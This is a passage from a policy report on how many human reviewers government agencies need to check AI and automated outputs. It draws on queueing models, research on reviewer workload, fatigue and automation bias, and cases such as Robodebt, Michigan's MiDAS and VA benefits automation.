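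Bartolucci and Vivo illustrate the effect with a task that takes an hour by hand. With AI, the reviewer spends 30 minutes on each draft, and 15% of drafts come back for more than two hours of rework. The average falls to 51 minutes, so AI saves time by a typical measure of productivity. But when the manual team would be busy half the time, their formula gives an average wait of 42 minutes with AI and 33 without. The waits are equal when the manual team would be busy about 76% of the time. Above that, the time AI saves outweighs the effect of the uneven workload, and at 90% the AI queue is clearly shorter.

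This is fairly good news for an agency that already has a backlog, since it is probably well above 76%. But AI helps such an agency only if review and rework together take less human time than doing the task by hand. That time may be hard to measure, because another team may handle the appeals, and some people never complain. Bartolucci and Vivo warn that an AI system looks cheaper than it is when its errors become someone else's work.

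Staff time alone is also a bad guide to how long a check should be. If each correction took one hour, the invented office could cut its checks from 6 minutes to 1 and save staff time overall, even if every error came back for correction. But it would send out 32 wrong letters a day instead of 13. If each correction took three hours, the same cut would increase total staff time, though the harm to claimants could be the same.

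*Due Process on Hold* (2026), a study of US call centres for SNAP, the federal food assistance programme, compares its own model with a standard staffing formula. The formula assumes that callers who hang up never call back, but many do, so it recommends too few staff. An agency makes much the same mistake if it staffs a review gate only for new outputs and forgets the ones that return.

### Why busy reviewers check fewer outputs

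The analysis so far assumes that every letter receives the same check. Real reviewers glance at a draft, judge how risky it seems and decide how much time to give it. Vague citations or missing calculations might prompt a closer look. Bartolucci and Vivo work out what a reviewer should do to minimize the combined harm from delay and missed errors.

Suppose a missed error costs $200 and a draft has a 10% chance of containing one, so the expected loss is $20. If the skill parameter is 0.3 and enough checking would find any error, checking at first removes this risk at a rate of 30% a minute, which is worth $6 a minute. If each minute of the reviewer's time costs $2 in delay to other cases, the draft is worth checking. The reviewer should stop when checking saves less than $2 a minute, after about 3.7 minutes.

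If the queue gets longer, each minute spent on this draft delays more people and so costs more. At $4 a minute, the reviewer should stop after about 1.4 minutes. Above $6, the reviewer should pass the draft without checking it, even though its risk hasn't changed. In general, a draft is worth checking only if its chance of error exceeds the cost of a reviewer's minute divided by the product of the skill parameter and the cost of a missed error. In this example, that threshold is 3.3% at $2 a minute and 15% at $9.

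Congestion thus reduces review even when reviewers are neither tired nor careless. Riskier work can have the same effect. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's calculations, the number of drafts stays the same but more of them are risky. Risky drafts take longer to check and create more rework, so reviewer time becomes scarcer and the threshold rises from about 11% to 33%.

Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, reach the same main result with a different model, in which software decides which cases go to a team of experts. The longer the backlog, the riskier a case must be before the software sends it to an expert. They also find that when the AI system becomes less reliable, the threshold should fall if the added risk outweighs the added congestion. This need not contradict Bartolucci and Vivo, because the two thresholds apply to different quantities. Wang and Rachev's applies to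 the system's own risk score, and after the system deteriorates, a low score no longer means a low risk.

There is little evidence that anyone behaves this way. Lijo ran an experiment in which an AI model, told the error rate and the costs, checked drafts by another AI. It checked more as the stated error rate rose, but switched abruptly between checking and not checking near the break-even point. This fits a threshold better than gradually shorter checks, but it is weak evidence about human officials.

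Whether a higher threshold is "rational" also depends on which costs the calculation includes. If the agency counts its own correction costs but leaves out the rent a claimant couldn't pay, it will set the threshold too high. The calculation takes the size of the team as fixed, so it may show the best that seven reviewers can do, but not whether seven is an acceptable number. Where the law requires meaningful human involvement in every decision, the agency can't lawfully save time by passing drafts unchecked.

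Wang and Rachev prove that if more cases need human review to meet a safety limit than the team can handle on average, either the queue grows indefinitely or the agency breaks its safety limit, whatever rule it uses to choose cases. They propose adding experts or accepting fewer cases.

An agency could write this into its procedures before it gets busy. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for Australia's industry department, recommend setting a maximum sustainable load per reviewer for each risk tier and period. When the load exceeds that maximum, the organisation has to slow the system, pause low-priority AI agents or add reviewers. For the invented office, a limit of 40 letters per reviewer per day would preserve the 80% utilisation, and with seven reviewers the system could send at most 280 letters a day for review. Managers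 would dislike the limit, but they would have to choose openly between fewer letters and more staff.

### What the models leave out

None of these papers fits its model to data from a government review gate, so their formulas are more useful for understanding how a queue behaves than for setting a staffing budget. Bartolucci and Vivo treat reviewers as one pooled team in which anyone can take any case. But in some offices one senior officer may have to approve every difficult case, and that officer can be overloaded while the team as a whole appears to have spare capacity. Bartolucci and Vivo also assume that work arrives at random around a steady rate, whereas many offices get bursts around deadlines, which make waits longer.

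The error curves are assumptions too. An agency could test its own curves by planting known errors in outputs and giving reviewers different amounts of time, though it would need a lot of outputs to tell a 3% miss rate from a 5% one.

The models also leave out fatigue. Bartolucci and Vivo keep the reviewer's skill constant however long the shift or the queue, and Wang and Rachev assume that human review is perfect. Time pressure and tiredness can change how well people check, and even a modest decline would mean many more reviewers are needed. If the skill parameter in the invented office fell from 0.3 to 0.2, a reviewer would need 9 minutes to catch what used to take 6, and the office would need twelve fully occupied reviewers instead of eight.

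## How do workload, fatigue and AI advice change a reviewer's judgement?

Reviewers with less time per case search less and approve more, and reviewers who see wrong AI advice often adopt it. People also miss rare errors more often than common ones. The evidence on time comes from a decade of real government decisions, while most of the evidence on AI advice comes from medicine and online experiments. There is much weaker evidence for the popular claim that officials' decisions deteriorate sharply as they tire.

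An agency needs to know which of these problems it has, because the remedies differ. Hiring more staff gives each reviewer more time, but it doesn't make anyone expect an error that occurs once a month.

### Less time per case

Examiners at the US Patent Office decide whether inventions deserve patents, and the office sets how long they should spend on each application. This allowance depends on the technical field and the examiner's grade on the federal pay scale. For decades, the office has cut it by roughly 10 to 15% with each promotion, presumably because it expects better examiners to work faster. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, Frakes and Wasserman (2014) followed about 9,000 examiners through these promotions, using records of 1.4 million applications.

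The study compared each examiner's decisions with the same examiner's decisions at a lower grade, so naturally lenient examiners don't distort the result. Supervisors mostly assign applications at random within a technical group, so promoted examiners shouldn't receive better inventions to review. Examiners also wait different lengths of time for promotion, which helps separate the effect of having less review time from the effect of gaining experience. The basic rules for overtime, bonuses and work credits stay the same from grade to grade.

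The table gives the hours for applications in artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, and the changes in outcomes across all fields.

| Grade | Hours per AI application | Grant rate compared with GS-7 | Four-year renewals compared with GS-7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | +2.8 points | +1.8 points |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | +6.4 | +0.9 |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | +10.2 | −3.3 |
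| GS-13 | 27.5 | +13.5 | −8.0 |
| GS-13, may sign some decisions alone | 25.3 | +16.1 | −15.4 |
| GS-14 | 23.4 | +19.0 | −21.7 |

The office granted 68% of applications overall, so a rise of 19 points is large. The rise shrinks to about 11 points after accounting for years of experience. Comparisons with the lowest grades are also slightly unfair, because GS-7 examiners received more applications from small firms. That difference disappears from GS-12 upwards, where the grant rate still rises by about 9 points.

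Examiners also searched less for "prior art", the earlier patents and publications that show an invention isn't new. On the patents they granted, the share of cited prior art that came from the examiner rather than the applicant fell by 4 percentage points, from an average of about 55%. Rejections for obviousness, which are the slowest to write because the examiner has to piece together several earlier sources, fell by 4.4 percentage points as a share of all rejections. Both changes are small next to the rise in grants, but the measures are crude. The obviousness figure, for instance, doesn't distinguish between an objection to one claim and an objection to twenty.

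It is harder to say whether the extra patents were invalid, since nobody can check the legal validity of a million patents. Frakes and Wasserman looked instead at whether owners paid to keep them in force. After eight years, owners were 42 percentage points less likely to renew a patent from a GS-14 examiner than one from a GS-7 examiner. Later patents also cited the extra ones less, although GS-14 patents ended up about level with GS-7 patents on that measure. These results suggest that the extra patents were worth less than average, but it is only a reasonable guess that they were invalid, because an owner may drop a valid patent that earns nothing.

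Shorter review time seems a more likely explanation for the rise in grants than weaker supervision. The last two promotions in the table let examiners sign off more of their own work, but grant rates also rose after earlier promotions that didn't. Supervisors may have relaxed informally, but they would have had to do so suddenly at each promotion and then slowly tighten up, because grant rates jumped at each promotion and eventually fell among examiners who stayed in the grade. By their ninth year at GS-14, examiners' grant rate was about 7 points lower than when they arrived. It is more likely that they learned to work within the shorter time.

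Approving an application was also easier than rejecting it. The law presumes that an application meets the requirements, so an examiner who can't set out a reason for rejecting it has to grant it. Reviewers of AI outputs are often in the same position, because they can accept an output with a click but have to give a reason for overriding it. In an office where refusals are quicker to write than approvals, time pressure might lead to more refusals.

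The patent records are the closest evidence there is on a government review gate, but examiners spend an average of 19 hours on an application, and halving that may not have the same effect as cutting a six-minute review to three. The records support the general direction of the review-time curve in the queueing models, but they don't show its shape for a benefits letter. They also suggest that more time would change decisions. Frakes and Wasserman calculate that the office would issue 60,000 to 80,000 fewer patents a year if every examiner had as much time per application as a GS-7 examiner.

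### Attention over a shift

Naito treats limits on sustained attention as well established, which they are in the laboratory. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand that moved in regular steps and to respond when it occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. Their detection rate fell by roughly 10 to 15% after the first half hour, then declined more slowly. Mackworth wanted to know why radar operators missed submarines, and his task suits that question. Casework is different because caseworkers read varied files and can usually set their own pace.

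A much larger trial, published by Sian Taylor-Phillips and colleagues in 2016, tested the effect of fatigue during real breast screening in England. Two readers examine each batch of mammograms there. In the trial, the second reader took some batches in a different order, so that the two readers wouldn't be at their most tired on the same women. The trial covered nearly 1.2 million women, and changing the order made no significant difference to the number of cancers found. This suggests that professionals can hold their attention through a short run of difficult cases, but each batch covered only a few dozen women, so the trial doesn't show whether they can do so for an eight-hour shift.

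Maria Ibanez and Michael Toffel reported in 2020 that US food-safety inspectors cited fewer violations as they carried out more inspections in a day. Ibanez and Toffel studied officials doing their normal jobs. But inspectors drive between restaurants and argue with managers, so they may tire for reasons that don't apply to reviewers at a desk.

"Decision fatigue" is the more specific idea that making one choice after another wears people down until they settle for the easy option. Its most famous evidence is a 2011 study by Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso of 1,112 parole rulings by eight Israeli judges. Prisoners won about 65% of cases at the start of a session and almost none at the end. After a meal break, the rate returned to about 65%.

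The same year, Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard objected that the order of cases wasn't random. The boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and prisoners without a lawyer, who lose more often, usually came last. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained when they controlled for legal representation. In 2016 Andreas Glöckner used simulations to raise another problem. Favourable rulings take longer, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will leave the quick refusals until the end. This scheduling could produce a good part of the drop in favourable rulings even if the judge isn't tired.

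Later tests have had mixed results. Jeffrey Linder and colleagues found in 2014 that the odds of a US primary care doctor prescribing antibiotics for a respiratory infection were 26% higher in the fourth hour of a session than in the first. But decision fatigue is based on "ego depletion", the theory that willpower is limited, and the evidence for that theory is disputed. In 2016 a group of 23 laboratories repeated a standard ego depletion experiment with more than 2,000 participants and found an effect close to zero. In 2025 David Andersson and colleagues studied calls to a Swedish medical advice line, where nurses don't choose the order of cases, and found no evidence of decision fatigue.

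A staffing plan should therefore not assume a fall from 65% to nearly zero. A modest decline over the day may well be real, as the food inspections suggest, but its size probably depends on the work, so an agency would have to measure it in its own office.

### Errors that reviewers stop expecting

Reviewers can also miss errors when they are fresh and have plenty of time, because errors are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

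Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe later tested this on radiologists by adding mammograms with known cancers to ordinary screening work, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same cases in a set where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. This is stronger evidence than the luggage task because experts were reading real images during their normal work.

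When people expect to find nothing, they seem to stop searching sooner and to want more convincing evidence before they report something. Hasty button-pressing may also explain part of the laboratory effect. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found in 2007 that volunteers missed far fewer rare targets if they could go back and correct their last answer. Wolfe's group then gave volunteers the same option in harder searches, and they still missed many of the rare targets. An "undo" button on a caseworker's screen would cost little to add and is probably worth having, but it won't help a caseworker who never saw the mistake.

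Reviewers may therefore catch a smaller share of errors as an agency's AI system improves. Suppose the invented benefits office sends out 400 letters a day and its reviewers miss errors at the rates in Wolfe's first experiment. If 10% of the letters contain errors, about six get past review each day. If 1% do, about one gets past. Claimants are better off with the improved system, even though reviewers miss nearly a third of its errors instead of a sixth. But the agency can't assume that reviewers who were good at catching a weak system's errors will catch the few that remain.

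People also learn to dismiss a system's warnings when it gives a great many and most of them don't matter. Prescribing software in hospitals and clinics has had this effect for years. Karen Nanji and colleagues reported in 2014 that US outpatient clinicians overrode 52.6% of 157,483 medication alerts. The researchers judged about 53% of a sample of the overrides appropriate, so a high override rate doesn't by itself show that people are careless. But the same figures imply that clinicians wrongly dismissed about a quarter of all the alerts.

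Jessica Ancker and colleagues studied workload more directly in 2017, using the records of 112 primary care clinicians. A clinician's likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder in the same visit, and fell further when reminders were repeated. The study was observational, and patients who set off many reminders may also be complicated cases for whom a standard reminder is often wrong. Still, a fraud flag is much like one of these reminders, and an agency that lowers its threshold to catch more fraud should expect staff to take each flag less seriously.

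### When the AI gives advice

Experiments on automation bias seem to contradict each other, partly because researchers test different things under that name. In 2023 Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three experiments from the Netherlands. Participants had to judge teachers whose predicted performance conflicted with other evidence. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. In the first two experiments, with 605 and 904 people, participants followed the algorithm no more than the expert. In the second, however, they followed a prediction of poor performance more readily when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, regardless of who or what made the prediction.

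The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, again found no special deference to the algorithm, and the stereotype effect disappeared. The researchers ran it soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm, and they suggest that the scandal had made officials more careful. This is some of the best evidence on public officials, but it only tests whether people trust a machine more than a human expert. Officials who show no special deference to an algorithm can still let its errors through if they follow wrong advice from either source.

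In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) also found selective trust among frontline officials, who trusted AI recommendations that confirmed their own professional judgement. Such a reviewer may look independent because they reject some advice, yet let through the errors they were already inclined to make.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether people would stop an AI system from discriminating. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one applicant to hire or lend to from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had already taken a test of arithmetic or trustworthiness. Some professionals worked alone. Others had advice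 from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" one that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told them which kind they had.

The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, but they didn't follow either very often. Even when the AI's grades clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always taking the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, meaning reluctance to take a machine's advice, and say they did not observe automation bias.

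The advice still changed who got the job or the loan. Professionals working alone favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women with the generic AI, which also led to discrimination against Italians. These results help reconcile two summaries from the Commission. EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that overseers largely ignored the advice, while EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) warned that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. Both can be true, because advice that has only a weak influence on each reviewer can still affect many applicants when it influences hundreds of reviewers in the same direction.

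In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants said they represented their employer's view and weren't willing to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override. The experiment used artificial choices and private-sector staff, so its percentages don't carry over to a benefits office, but staff in public agencies may also be reluctant to challenge their employer's guidelines.

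#### Language models in medicine

Medical experiments show much stronger deference. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

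Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic accuracy, against 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Since half of their cases had no planted error, the loss of accuracy on the flawed cases was probably about twice as large. The effect was large even after a fairly long training course, of the kind that several of the rules on government AI rely on. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the physicians would have done better on their own.

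*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an earlier experiment with radiologists that found even more deference. Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers dropped from 82% to 46%. Experience helped a good deal, but even the very experienced readers got most of the mammograms with wrong suggestions wrong, either by following the suggestion or by making some other mistake.

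Ordinary practice may differ. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a real-world trial in which some doctors received help from a chatbot before the consultation. The researchers couldn't distinguish these doctors' notes from those of doctors without it, and found no significant differences in diagnosis, tests or treatment plans. This is evidence against wholesale copying. It is weaker evidence about what doctors do when the chatbot is wrong, because nobody planted errors.

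Doctors can also make too little use of good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites an earlier randomised study in which access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve physicians' reasoning, even though the model did well on its own.

#### Who takes part, and what they see

Differences in participants and tasks may explain some of the disagreement. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Many of the nine used paid online workers who knew little about the task and had good reason to finish quickly. The other four all used experts on a task that fitted their work. Where studies did find automation bias in similar participants, the signs were much weaker.

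This offers little reassurance to agencies with experienced caseworkers, because the radiologists were experts on a familiar task and still followed wrong suggestions. Incentives may matter as much as expertise, since online workers paid per task hurry, and so do officials with a daily quota. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says more cautiously that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability.

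AI advice has improved some decisions similar to government work. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool for checking requests for default judgments, which courts can grant when a defendant doesn't respond. Reviewers without the tool did worse than the tool alone on every requirement they had to check. Reviewers who used the tool caught most of its mistakes and did better than the tool alone on most requirements. They accepted some wrong recommendations on questions that unassisted reviewers got right, but they gained more from the correct recommendations than they lost from the wrong ones.

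Benefits caseworkers also have a lot to gain from AI advice. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, tested caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits on difficult eligibility questions. Without a chatbot, they answered 49% correctly. Others were given a chatbot whose accuracy the researchers varied from 53%, barely better than the caseworkers alone, to 100%. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a trial and a 14-week pilot, also in Los Angeles, in which a chatbot improved caseworkers' accuracy by an average of 40%, with the biggest gains on the hardest cases. *Due Process on Hold* says such chatbots help with factual questions when they are accurate. However, these caseworkers were using the chatbot to find answers, which is a different task from that of a reviewer at a gate, who has to check whether an existing answer is wrong.

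How an AI presents its advice affects reviewers' accuracy. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence, the kind an agency would most want a person to check. Showing people the AI's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points where the AI was right and made no significant difference where it was wrong. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its outputs adopted its answer more than half the time.

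*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports a better result from a fact-checking experiment, which also used cases where the AI was unsure. When people saw only the evidence the AI had gathered, along with search results, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on cases the AI had judged correctly. On cases it had got wrong, their accuracy was 64.0%, not significantly different from 61.5% without help. The more persuasive displays helped more when the AI was right but did more harm when it was wrong, so they brought no overall gain. A benefits agency could copy the evidence-only display by showing the relevant payslip and rule before the AI's recommendation, though reviewers would need enough time to read them.

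## What have governments done when they lacked reviewers?

Governments with more outputs than their staff can check have removed the review, kept it with fewer people, let cases wait, or limited what the system may do. In the two best-documented cases, Robodebt in Australia and MiDAS in Michigan, the governments removed the review and later had to refund people they had wrongly pursued for money. Both systems matched records and applied fixed rules rather than using AI in the current sense, but agencies that buy AI now face much the same staffing decision.

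### Removing the review

#### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran a scheme, popularly known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid welfare benefits. The fullest account is *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), the report of a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland.

The department had compared its records with tax data for years before the scheme began. If an employer had reported more income than a person had declared, a compliance officer checked the file for an explanation and contacted the person. The officer could also get payslips from the employer. Staff did about 20,000 of these reviews a year, so the department picked the files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment.

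The officer's check mattered because benefits depended on income in each fortnight, while the tax data often gave only a total for the year. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lost the job, and claimed benefits in the second half while correctly declaring no income. Spreading the total over 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 in each, including the fortnights on benefits, so the person seems to owe money. A few payslips would show that the income was earned before the claim. Officers had used averages before, but only in limited circumstances and often with the person's agreement.

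Under Robodebt, the department applied the average automatically unless it accepted other information from the person. It expected most cases to run entirely online. In passages from the inquiry's report reprinted by Self-Employed Australia, Holmes says the aim was to "reduce (and preferably obviate) human involvement" at the department's end, and calls this critical to the predicted savings.

By late 2016 the department was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine. That was about as many cases in a week as officers had previously reviewed in a year. Continuing the old check at that pace would have taken roughly fifty times as many officer hours. The department instead left the work to recipients, some of whom had to find payslips from jobs they had left years earlier.

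The higher volume also brought in weaker cases. Officers had been reviewing the files most likely to show a real overpayment, so the share of false debts would probably have risen even if they had checked every new file just as carefully.

In November 2019 the Australian government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt it had calculated from averages was unlawful. When the court approved a settlement in 2021, the judge said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people.

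Keeping the officers would have prevented some of this, but only if they had kept doing their old job. Services Australia, as the department is now called, lists a "PAYG Manual Intervention Process" among the scheme's stages. Staff handled cases at that stage, but they also used averages when people didn't send payslips. Officers required to apply that unlawful rule would reach the same debts as the computer, but more slowly.

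#### MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency switched on the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. Among other things, it searched for fraud by comparing benefit claims with employers' records, going back as far as six years. According to press reports, the agency shed about 400 employees, around a third of its staff, at about the same time.

A federal appeals court described the process in 2019, in a case that claimants had brought over the system. One rule spread a person's earnings evenly over a three-month period, so someone who worked for six weeks and then claimed benefits for the next seven would look as if they had hidden wages, much as in Robodebt.

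The system then sent the person a multiple-choice questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer checked. If they didn't reply within ten days, the system could find them guilty of fraud without any employee looking at the case. The penalty was four times the disputed amount, on top of repayment and interest. The state collected the money by taking tax refunds and part of people's wages.

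The agency stopped issuing fully automated fraud findings in 2015 and later reviewed 62,784 findings from the system's first 22 months. It reversed 85% of the 40,195 that the system had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that had involved staff. (A better-known figure of 93% comes from an earlier batch of 22,427 automated findings.)

In these figures, the error rate was about half as high when staff were involved, but their involvement may not have caused the difference, because the agency didn't assign cases to staff at random. For example, if people who answered the questionnaire were more likely to get an employee's attention, the two groups would have differed from the start. "Some" staff involvement could also mean anything from a full investigation to one routine step. And the later reviewers knew that the system had been discredited, which may have made them more willing to reverse its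 findings.

The figures also cover only findings that the agency issued. When an employee looked at a flag and dropped it, there was no finding to reverse. Suppose staff received 100 flags, of which 85 were false, and passed on all 15 true ones. For 44% of their findings to be wrong, they would have had to pass on about 12 false flags and stop the other 73, or 86% of the false ones. But if only 44% of the flags they received were false, they could have produced the same error rate by approving every flag. The agency's figures are consistent with either possibility.

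They do show that staff involvement wasn't enough. Even with an employee involved, the agency had to withdraw nearly half of its fraud findings.

#### Death benefits for veterans' families

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has removed human review from some decisions that favour the claimant. When a veteran dies of an illness or injury connected to military service, the surviving family can claim a monthly payment. VA's system reads the death certificate and other documents and applies fixed rules. If the claim meets all of them, the system can grant the benefit, authorise payment and send the letter without staff involvement. It never refuses a claim, and passes those it can't grant to staff.

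The VA inspector general's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) examined about 8,100 of these grants from a 12-month period. The evidence supported most of them, but at least 2% led to improper payments, worth $2.7 million or more. Nearly all the decisions or letters had some legal or procedural defect. Some defects were trivial, such as listing information in the wrong order, but others could affect future claims. At least 7,000 letters left out "favorable findings", which are facts that VA has accepted and generally has to honour in those claims.

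An analyst reported in April 2020, just before the launch, that the decisions didn't list all the evidence. The benefits office closed the report that month without changing anything, and the inspector general found the problem still happening in late 2025. Staff also make mistakes, but a faulty rule repeats the same mistake until someone rewrites the rule.

Rules can also go out of date. VA OIG's *Delays in Pension Automation Updates* (2025) describes how the system got burial benefits wrong because its updates came late. According to MeriTalk, the inspector general estimated from a sample of 150 claims that 83% of 12,500 automated claims contained an error. An experienced employee can apply a new rule as soon as they learn of it, but the system can't apply it until a programmer adds it.

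VA used a weaker checklist for automated decisions than for those made by staff, although stricter checks afterwards could have made up for the missing reviewer. The checklist for automated decisions covered whether the system had worked properly and reached the right result, but not whether the decision letter met all the legal requirements. A 2022 law had required VA to plan for automation that "should not be end-to-end", but VA did not tell Congress in its plan that some of these grants were automated from end to end.

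VA may have had enough staff to keep a reviewer here. If each check took 30 minutes, reviewing 8,100 grants would take about 4,050 hours a year, or the work of about four employees each checking for five hours a day.

Adding a reviewer would not make the decisions reliable either. VA OIG's *Review of VBA’s Processing of Adverse Actions for Service-Connected Disability Compensation* (2026) estimated that claims processors made at least one error in about 34% of cases involving cuts to veterans' disability payments. Cutting a payment is a different task from granting a death benefit, and probably a harder one, so comparing the two error rates can't show whether people or software do better.

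#### An "untenable" reviewer

In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, said at a conference that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore". Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, reported that Rojas wanted AI agents to do the work and report back to staff.

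Rojas set conditions for letting agents run alone. The agents should have "minimal privileges, minimal role". The agency should have a good risk management framework, have analysed its networks and have a strong "demilitarized zone", a buffer between its internal systems and the outside world. It should also monitor its networks and tools continuously under "zero trust", a security approach in which no user or program gets access just because it is already inside the network.

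These conditions are sensible for IT security, Rojas's field, because they limit the damage an agent can do by reaching systems it shouldn't. They would protect a benefits claimant much less, because an agent with very few privileges can still write a wrong letter, and network monitoring won't detect it. His remarks are also one manager's view, and they don't establish how many reviewers the department has lost or which of its systems now run without a reviewer.

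Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser to the chief information officer at US Customs and Border Protection, took the opposite view at the same event. He favoured keeping humans in the loop and compared deploying AI to giving a gun to a child, saying "you are still responsible for the consequences". That is a good reason not to treat a staff shortage as an excuse, but it doesn't solve the shortage. Rojas was addressing what an agency has the resources to do, while Phogat was addressing who is to blame when something goes wrong.

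### Keeping the review with fewer people

VA takes a different approach in its much larger disability programme, where software helps prepare claims and employees decide them. In fiscal year 2025, the programme supported more than 6.9 million veterans and relatives at a cost of over $195 billion. At a congressional hearing in July 2026, lawmakers questioned whether VA still had enough employees for this approach to work.

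The main tool, Automated Decision Support, gathers evidence from a veteran's records and shows the employee which requirements the claim appears to meet. For example, it can check whether a Navy veteran served close enough to certain areas to qualify for a presumption that their illness is connected to service. If so, the employee's screen marks that requirement as satisfied.

Robert Orifici, a senior VA technology official, told the hearing that "every disability claim is decided by a trained VA employee". Nikki Budzinski, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, answered that VA had lost too many such employees. FedScoop's *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress* describes "staff cuts to 2,700 claims examiners since January 2025", which probably means that 2,700 examiners left, not that 2,700 remain. Budzinski also said that the tools often produced incorrect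 information, which slowed examiners down and made them feel like unpaid software testers, while VA punished those who missed production targets.

VA has evidence that the arrangement works. At an earlier hearing, officials said the average time to process a claim had fallen from 141 days in January 2025 to 81 days, and that accuracy was above 94%, the highest in two years. Democrats replied that VA's other accuracy measure was 83.31%, according to Government Executive's *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing* (2026).

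Both figures can be right because a claim may cover several issues, such as a bad knee, hearing loss and the date payment should start. The higher figure is the share of issues that VA decided correctly, and the lower one is the share of claims with no errors. If a claim has three issues and each has a 94% chance of being right, the chance that the whole claim is right is 0.94³, or about 83%. VA reasonably prefers the issue-based figure because it shows managers where the errors are. But about one claim in six still has at least one wrong issue, which leaves the veteran with a wrong decision.

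Neither figure shows how well employees check the tool's output. To find out, VA would have to compare similar claims with and without the tool and record how long employees spent on each. A drop in processing time isn't enough to tell, because it could come from faster evidence gathering, which would be harmless, or from hurried decisions.

The critics' evidence has a similar weakness. Katz (2026), in *The VA's Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to 'Egregious' Mistakes*, reported that pending "higher-level reviews", in which veterans ask VA to look at a decision again, had doubled since President Trump took office. More errors would produce that result, but so would deciding more claims or having fewer people to handle the reviews. One veteran's refusal letter discussed medical issues unrelated to his case. He attributed this to copying and pasting from another veteran's letter, which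 a rushed employee could do without AI.

More recently, Hogan (2026), in *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar*, reported employees' complaints that an automated claims tool makes mistakes that can delay or deny benefits. Employees are well placed to notice bad output, but we can't tell from their accounts how many mistakes they miss.

One case from the July hearing shows how a human fallback can fail. A veteran filed a claim for 14 conditions using free software that shifted the form's layout. The automated intake system couldn't read the form and sent it to an employee, who entered the first condition and left out the other 13. In the exchange published by Congressman Tom Barrett's office as *Barrett, VA Officials Discuss IT Modernization And Claim Processing* (2026), a VA official said the automation had worked as intended and the employee had made the mistake.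 When Barrett asked where VA's error reports would count the 13 missing conditions, the official didn't know.

Almost everyone at the hearing wanted to keep people involved. The Veterans of Foreign Wars, a veterans' organisation, went furthest. In its testimony, *PACT Act Implementation*, Orto said that a qualified employee must review everything AI produces or helps to produce before VA acts on it. In *VA Disability Benefits*, Thomas (2026), speaking for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, called a human in the loop "vital" and warned of a severe shortage of federal staff with AI expertise. Neither Orto nor Thomas estimated how many examiners such review would take. Without that number, VA can keep an employee's name on every decision and still satisfy Orifici's description while employees spend less time on each one.

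#### The Pentagon's responsible AI staff

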